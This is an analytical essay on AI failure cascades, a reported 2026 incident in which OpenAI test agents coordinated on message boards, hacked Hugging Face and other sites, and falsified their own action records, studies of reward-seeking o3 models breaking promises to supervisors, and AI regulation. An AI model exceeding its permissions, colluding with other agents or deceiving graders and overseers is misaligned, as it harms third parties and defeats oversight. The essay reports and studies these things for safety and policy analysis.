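Time made a large difference, but only where somebody could use it. The records on Minab stayed wrong for years because the people who knew about the school had no connection to the people choosing targets. Five seconds were enough in Chicago because traders and their programs could check prices again before selling. Sending a boarding party takes much longer than firing a missile, so the officials who doubted the report on the ship still had time to call the operation off.

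Slack, meaning spare time, money or capacity, also limited the harm after the fault had spread. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010, and investors had enough money to rescue Knight, but no one could reverse the strike on Minab. This is a reason to give automation more freedom where people can undo its mistakes, and to insist on slower checks where they cannot.

The checks that worked used information the fault had not affected. In June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents caused American command posts to display large numbers of incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers compared the displays with data from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. A second computer reading the same faulty signal would have shown the same false attack. Similarly, an officer who asked the analyst's chatbot to check its own report might well have received the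 same answer about the ship.

These cases are a small, unrepresentative sample. Near misses become public only when somebody catches them and then talks to a reporter, so people may have acted on other false reports without learning they were false. Many more faults probably stop so early that nobody writes about them. The cases can help people decide which safeguards to build, but not estimate how often a small AI error will become a large one.

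None of these cases came near an existential outcome. The false alarms of 1962 and 1980 involved nuclear weapons but not AI, and people stopped both long before anyone fired. The market failures cost money, and even a clash over the Chinese ship would have needed many further mistakes to become a nuclear war. The cases support the claim that ordinary faults can spread quickly and kill many people, but not the further claim that such faults could do damage from which humanity never recovers.

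It is also uncertain whether the same defences would hold against a much larger failure. In each case where the failure was contained, help came from people or systems outside the failing part, such as an exchange, a group of investors or a second set of sensors. If most banks, hospitals and armies depended on a few similar models, a shared fault could leave fewer outsiders able to help.

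## Whether recent AI incidents were ordinary faults or loss of control

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, and said it did not know which model was responsible. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the intruders were its own agents. Critics of OpenAI have since treated the attack as bad engineering, while many people who fear an AI takeover see it as an early version of what they had predicted.

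### What happened in July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and some of the agents reached the internet. One team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage on the same server in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Their repairs happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed.

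The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. None of its models had solved 198 of the tasks, and many of the tasks were probably impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, is the fullest outside account. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the tasks. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 of them found a new message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which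 the public can use.

The agents had already found a way to work out the hidden codes without doing the tasks, so they did not need Hugging Face to get them. But they had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the grader would also check how they got each code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their score.

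Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alert on 19 July finally led staff to investigate and begin halting the tests.

### Malware or misalignment

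Jim Stewartson, who has run software teams for decades, thinks "malware" is an adequate word for the agents. In *“Swarms of Rogue Agents” Means MALWARE* (2026), he describes them as thousands of copies of one program using brute force on a problem that OpenAI had told them to solve. He would fire the managers responsible and shut the product down until it "stops committing crimes". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute likewise blames neglected engineering. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, borrows the term "normal accident" from Charles Perrow.

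OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold.

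"Malware" describes the damage well, and a program can get out of hand without having a mind. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. But the worm could only follow the instructions Morris had written for breaking into other machines. Nobody had given the agents instructions for attacking Hugging Face, and they had been told to use only the specified flaw. When OpenAI's repairs removed one message board, the agents found another way to communicate within days.

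*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at a task in ways its makers did not intend. OpenAI has moved toward this view. On 21 July, Sam Altman called the attack a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). By late August, the company was calling it a "warning shot" and attributing it to four kinds of misalignment: cheating to get a high score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

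The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence for this reading, because software with an ordinary fault does not write objections to what it is doing. Many agents wrote that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized, and then carried on. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main attack, over 90% joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

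A reader's comment under a post by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, suggests more simply that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. That explains most of what happened, but not why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. OpenAI thinks the agents learned this cooperation when it trained them to work in teams. If so, they applied a useful skill where nobody wanted them to, which is a form of misalignment but doesn't require any hidden ambition.

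The evidence about motives has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI chose the period the outside investigators could examine. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model misled them. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. Answering those questions would help most in choosing between the readings.

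Both readings can be true, because poor isolation and monitoring explain why the agents succeeded, while the agents' training explains why they tried. Better-behaved agents would have done no harm on the same badly protected network, and the same agents on a well-monitored network would probably have set off an alarm before reaching Hugging Face. The disagreement is over Khlaaf's further claim that the models have no autonomy or intent, and some of it is about words. An engineer who says that an agent "wanted" a high score may mean only that it kept changing its methods to get one, not that it felt anything.

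### What each reading predicts

| | Security failure | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Later incidents | Mostly where companies supervise agents poorly; rarer as they improve | Also in tasks unrelated to hacking; harder to detect as models improve |
| Main repair | Isolation, monitoring and clear authority to stop a test | Training that rewards agents for stopping and staying within limits |
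| Evidence against it | Supervised agents keep attacking systems | Better supervision ends the attempts as well as the damage |

Several more cases came to light that autumn. The most informative involved agents that OpenAI had asked to answer questions about Australia. When they could not find the answers in public sources, they broke into a government health statistics site and downloaded unpublished figures, but no patient records. A security engineer told Deutscher (2026) that these agents had treated a restriction "as an obstacle rather than a boundary". Her article, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports that the nonprofit Transluce also traced an attack on Data USA, a public statistics site, to OpenAI's agents.

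These agents had no hacking task, so ExploitGym's instructions to hack cannot explain what they did. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed attacks by their own systems. Both points favour the view that something in the training is at fault. But the Australian case also happened during an internal test, where trouble would be likely if the other reading is right. And an incident that became public in September may have happened before OpenAI improved its safeguards, so the new cases do not show whether the improvements worked.

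Public reports are a poor measure of how often AI incidents happen. Researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German wiki, and the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says OpenAI then promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Stewartson reproduces a post about an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In these, a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though many of the incidents may have been trivial.

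In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. She also makes the boldest prediction, that by about the end of February 2027 the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation might then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring, and gradually take over the company's research. Her forecast about ability is testable in principle, but a company with a well-hidden operation would look much like a company without one.

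OpenAI has responded with both monitoring and training. It now requires the reasoning of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training agents to report broken tasks, distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and stay within their permissions on long jobs.

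The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix the training but do not know how. The hundredfold reduction gives some reason for more hope about safeguards, but how much depends on the starting rate. If half of all agents would have attacked something, the reduction would still leave 0.5%, or 100 agents out of 20,000. A single agent may also be enough to find a weakness and tell the rest.

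Giving agents credit for saying "this cannot be done" is an ordinary repair that might help a great deal, because it would give them less reason to cheat. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks from tests would be less useful, because customers will also ask agents for things that cannot be done.

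### The "hot mess" measurements

Whether AI failures tend to be erratic or consistent is a question that researchers can study without waiting for an incident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 120 has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its squared error is 400. A model that outputs 80 half the time and 120 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and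 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar formula based on probabilities.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, among other tasks. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones were also more erratic, although about equally accurate. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, but this result suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the pattern.

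The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions and seemed to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The paper drew objections within days of its release, mainly to that conclusion. RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that the measure is a ratio, so a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever made a mistake. RobertM also thinks the results for size suggest the opposite, since most models became more consistent or stayed the same as they grew. A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and that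 some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures that need different remedies.

The measure also compares separate attempts rather than the steps within one attempt. If a hundred agents each spent a week on a different harmful plan, their results would vary a great deal even though every agent had been persistent. The July attack was partly like this. The agents wasted days on a check that did not exist and interfered with one another, but they kept working towards a better score.

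Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believed the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. That case is more relevant to agents that had learned to cheat on tests.

### Siding with the grader

Developers train many models by having an automatic grader score the models' work. A model might learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

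In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were trying to please their grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run that included no safety training. To change what the models believed, they trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leaders preferred double, and another learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so if both copies follow the grader's preference, the model is probably trying to please the grader.

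Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the stage of training mattered much less. This suggests that the models were learning something specific to graders, not just becoming more responsive to documents.

The researchers then tested a more important choice. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

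| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version therefore kept its promise most reliably when it had been taught that its developers cared more about finishing the task. It had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the invented beliefs did not create the dishonesty. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

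This tendency is consistent and grew with training, though the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main kinds of coding task. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known authority. The method worked well when that authority was a grader or company leader, but when it was the user, the method gave the right answer on only one of four sets of tasks. o3 is also older than the models behind the July attack, and the public never used these versions of it.

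The findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can be erratic in how it does a task and still consistently favour whatever it predicts will score well, as the agents in July seem to have done. Both papers give developers a reason to worry about what their training rewards. Højmark's results also complicate OpenAI's plan to use graders that reward agents for stopping safely. An agent might learn to stop only when it predicts that it is being graded, and in OpenAI's tests it would behave the same as an agent that had learned to stop safely in general.

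### From one incident to the next

The July attack was not a loss of control in the strict sense. FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents never copied their model out of the company, so it kept running on OpenAI's computers. Staff could stop the agents once they knew what was happening. The Institute for Security and Technology publishes a scale of warnings about loss of control, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the attack as documented evidence of a worrying pattern. That seems fair, since the people who could have stopped the agents did not understand what was happening and so did not stop them for eleven days.

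A missing monitor is an ordinary cause, but the damage it allows depends on what the agents can do. Activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by July 12, a week before OpenAI's alert. By then, many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack had produced nothing useful for fooling the automatic grader. At least a fifth of the agents the investigators studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of those records as an experiment. They were trying to deceive the grader, not OpenAI's staff. More capable agents with the same poor supervision might run for longer, find something they could use, or hide their actions from people too.

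The attack does not show a drive to take over either. The agents broke into computers to get a better score on a test. Some started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group in general, which fits the theoretical argument that power helps with almost any goal, but they could have picked up that habit from training in teamwork. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) in the first days said the attack was far from the worst behaviour that safety researchers fear.

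Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, calls the idea that AI systems will realise they are being exploited and rise up "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). Nothing that happened in July suggests he is wrong about that. But the agents attacked Hugging Face without resenting anyone, so the absence of a rebellion offers little protection.

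More incidents of the same kind would not settle the argument, because each would again combine a weak safeguard with an agent that exploited it. Controlled tests could do more. A company could run the same agents many times on a sealed copy of its network, varying whether the task is possible, whether the agents are monitored, and what they believe about the grader. If it published how often the agents attacked something in each condition, outsiders could see how much of the behaviour better safeguards remove and how much remains in the model.

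## Whether the same measures reduce both kinds of risk

If the same laws protected people from both biased software and an AI takeover, governments could pass them without deciding whether AI might cause extinction. Several measures, such as incident reporting and outside audits, come close to protecting against both. The most drastic proposals do not, and some could make mundane risks worse.

### The argument from human frailty

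People cause most AI disasters, or at least let them happen. Developers use poor data, officials trust software too much, and legislators put their own interests first. Swoboda and colleagues call such limitations human frailties. From critics' remarks in the press, they reconstruct an argument that dealing with these frailties would be enough. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people fail in some way.
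2. People can therefore reduce the existential risk by reducing the failings that lead to it.
3. There are good reasons to reduce those failings anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on takeover scenarios.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, one of these critics, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". The argument does not depend on a takeover being impossible. The attack on Hugging Face seems to support the argument, since OpenAI's agents probably could not have done much if OpenAI had isolated and monitored them properly.

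Swoboda and colleagues object that the conclusion does not follow. Knowing which failings matter may require studying how a takeover could happen. For example, letting test agents write to a shared server looks like a minor lapse unless someone considers that the agents might use it to coordinate. OpenAI also had software that could have raised the alarm by reading the agents' reasoning, but nobody would build such software without first imagining a model that plans things its developers don't want.

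They also doubt that every AI catastrophe requires a human failing. Several researchers working separately might each publish a harmless result, and together the results might make something dangerous possible. A defender of the argument can reply that combining them without enough care is a failing. But if we trace decisions back far enough, we can blame any technological disaster on somebody's failing. The argument then becomes trivial, because a government can't act on advice as general as "reduce human failings". A defender who names particular failings instead may again need to study takeovers to choose them.

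People may also be unable to overcome their frailties in time, especially if they get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. They think this may justify more drastic precautions. The disagreement is also a reason to doubt that experts would design those precautions well.

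Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks. The argument therefore supports ordinary regulation but does not show that it is enough.

### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake. Decisions about today's systems affect which systems and institutions exist later, and research that makes AI more reliable or easier to understand can help reduce both kinds of risk.

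Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas went further in 2021 and suggested that the camps did not need to settle their differences. They used the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One of their examples was protecting public debate from manipulation by AI. Someone worried about present harm might support this because propaganda misleads voters, while someone worried about extinction might support it because a society that cannot agree on facts will handle dangerous AI badly.

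Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher wrote *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* in 2023, when the dispute had become much more hostile. They recommended evaluating particular risks separately from the politics of risk, and warned that otherwise society might manage neither short-term nor long-term risks.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is less hopeful. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but argues that this is impossible while one side treats extinction as categorically more important than present harm. Once a calculation counts all future people, the paper argues, preventing extinction outweighs the rights of people alive now, so this framework is "designed to override the other".

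This objection is serious when a foundation has to divide a budget, but weaker when both sides want the same law. A person who puts extinction first and a person who puts civil rights first can both vote to protect whistleblowers. Many people who fear extinction also think it is likely enough to matter even without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues themselves describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, countries then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with an existential threat.

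The proposals have had some success in Europe. Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs the scientific panel that advises on the European Union's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In November 2026 he discussed cooperation with the Act's advisory forum, which had just elected a co-chair from a digital rights group, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe.

Progress in the United States has mostly come from the states. A year after vetoing the bill on catastrophic risk, California's governor signed a milder one that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and protects employees who report serious dangers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that both sides wanted transparency, audits and legal protection for safety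 researchers. They had yet to see concrete federal action on any of these.

Some people agree on policy for opposite reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. The post argues that because AI is not normal, Western countries must not slow down their defences while their adversaries improve their means of attack.

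### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Effect on mundane risks | Effect on the risk of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals faulty and biased products | Reveals early misbehaviour, if companies must report near misses |
| Liability | Makes careless companies pay | Limited by what a company can pay |
| Outside audits | Can detect discrimination and false claims | Can detect dangerous abilities and missing safeguards |
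| Better security | Protects personal data | Makes it harder to steal a model, or for agents to get out |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps employees report harm that a company hides | Does the same |
| A right to appeal to a person | Corrects many wrong decisions | Little or none |
| Limits on open models | Prevent some misuse, but strengthen big companies | Keep dangerous models where somebody can switch them off |
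| Licences for a few developers | Concentrate power | Leave fewer companies to supervise |
| A pause in training | Slows some job losses and data centres; leaves existing software in use | Gives researchers more time |
| Limits on capability | Little effect on simple software | Keep AI within what people can control, if companies obey them |

A measure that serves both purposes can still leave out something that one of them requires. The AI Act counts deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, so one reporting system can cover both a biased benefits program and an attack on a power grid. But a system that requires reports only after harm has occurred would miss some of the most useful warnings of a loss of control. When OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for one another in May, they had not yet attacked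 Hugging Face. A law meant to catch such behaviour would also need to cover near misses.

Liability is limited in a different way, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a company is worth $50 billion, a disaster costing $100 billion and one costing $10 trillion would both bankrupt it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

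Audits for the two purposes also require different people and evidence. An auditor checking whether software discriminates against job applicants needs records of who applied and who was rejected. Checking whether a model would hide its actions from its developers requires access to the model and the skill to test it. A law can give both auditors access to a company, but neither can easily do the other's job.

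Whistleblower protection can more easily address both kinds of risk because the law does not have to predict what an employee will report. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Such agreements could stop staff from reporting either a biased product or an AI agent that had escaped.

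Some measures reduce only one kind of risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which is a sensible way to make a chatbot less prejudiced but may do nothing about a system that seeks power. Similarly, Robodebt's victims needed a rule requiring the government to prove their debts, but such a rule is irrelevant to superintelligence.

Limits on capability address dramatic risks better than mundane ones. The Next Web reported on 30 November 2026 that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The proposal responds directly to the fear of superintelligence, but a hiring program that discriminates would be far below any such limit. A pause would do more for people who worry about jobs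 and data centres, though welfare agencies could continue to use the software they already have.

### Restricting access or preparing for harm

Narayanan and Kapoor think some measures against a takeover would do harm. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they use "nonproliferation" to mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers the models learned in training, so anyone can run or change them.

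Someone who fears superintelligence may want only a few companies to develop powerful AI, because governments can watch a few companies more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, hacking or exploitation. They want powerful AI to be widely available so that no company dominates and defenders have good tools too. They argue that a compromise would not work well, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase the other.

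They prefer resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit harm and recover from it. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

- **Protecting society in general:** for example, supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building knowledge and skills:** funding research on risks, making developers more transparent, and hiring technical experts in government.
- **Preparing specific defences:** early warning systems, reports of harm, whistleblower protection, and help for those who defend against attacks.
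- **Spreading AI and control over it:** promoting competition and open models, and dividing oversight among several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor think both sides should be able to support all the proposed measures except spreading AI and control over it more widely, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend doing so cautiously, while being ready to change course.

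They oppose restriction because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so a ban would require ever more intrusive enforcement. They also argue that if thousands of products rely on a few permitted models, one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on secrecy will also be badly prepared if somebody steals a model. They favour defences outside the model, such as screening orders for biological materials, which also work against attackers who do not use AI.

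The point about shared flaws is good, but competition may solve less of the problem than its advocates hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, because officials feared it would help criminals. Courts and later administrations removed many restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Nuclear weapons were easier to restrict because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, while AI has no equivalent bottleneck.

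Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restriction can give defenders time. If developers test a model before releasing it, for example, defenders may be able to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the delay to be a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that governments should urgently invest in defences for schools, hospitals, power grids and other places that lack them.

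But they also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. They describe the US government as bad at providing what resilience needs, which is new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. An official can much more quickly order a few companies to delay a product. A delay of a few months may therefore be worthwhile, though it will do little good if nobody uses the time to prepare.

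A more fundamental reply is that resilience may come too late for some failures. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but people could not recover from extinction or from permanently losing control of their armies. Resilience also includes measures that prevent harm, such as stronger security. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against human hackers would work against a misaligned AI too. This is plausible if the AI has to break into a system from outside, but not if people have already put it in charge of that system.

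Changing course later can also be hard. A government can lift a ban on an open model, but a ban imposed after people have downloaded the model cannot retrieve the copies. This favours caution about releasing models that might cause a permanent catastrophe. Licensing is hard to reverse too, because the few companies that hold licences will have the money and motive to keep competitors out. Whether people accept that drawback will usually depend on how likely they think an AI takeover is, which brings back the original disagreement.

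### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates both kinds of risk, in separate chapters. The "high-risk" systems it covers include software for decisions about jobs, credit, public benefits and policing. Other rules cover "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes the European Commission's list of systemic risks, which includes loss of control, chemical and biological incidents, and threats to fundamental rights.

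| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sell the software and organizations that use it | The few companies that develop the models |
| Main duties | Check data for bias, keep records and allow human oversight | Test models, reduce risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
| When the rules apply | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
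| Who enforces them | Mostly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to comply. They published one in October 2026 and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and says that the postponement only bought time.

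Because of the delay, the welfare agency that scores benefit claims for fraud will not be required until December 2027 to assess such a system's possible effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. In November 2026, the Commission was still asking for comments on a template for the assessment. People harmed before the requirement applies can still rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data, such as those the Dutch data protection authority used in the childcare scandal.

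Some rules about present harm already apply. The Act has banned some practices since February 2025. According to 第一财经日报, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot since August 2026, and a ban on AI systems that create child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December.

The EU can already enforce its rules on systemic risk, while many of its rules on discrimination are on hold. Missing standards and complaints about the burden on business explain the delay better than fear of a takeover does, though critics of extinction talk could point to the contrast.

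The AI Office has considerable formal powers to enforce the systemic-risk rules. It can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work much better for a model on a company's own computers than for an open model that thousands of people had copied.

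The unit responsible for enforcing the EU AI Act has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Eight think tanks want it to have 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

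These questions show how much the Commission still depends on the companies. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In an open letter, Stuart Russell and others asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about their models. It is also unclear how far the Act applies inside a laboratory, because it mainly regulates models that companies offer in the EU, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal research model.

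Enforcing the rules on high-risk systems will take less specialized knowledge of AI than testing models for loss of control, but it will take many more inspectors, because thousands of employers, banks and public bodies use these systems. Authorities in the EU's 27 countries will do most of this work. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would be the contact point. Hiring more experts in Brussels to test models would not help those authorities check software used to screen job applicants, so the EU will have to pay for both kinds of enforcement.
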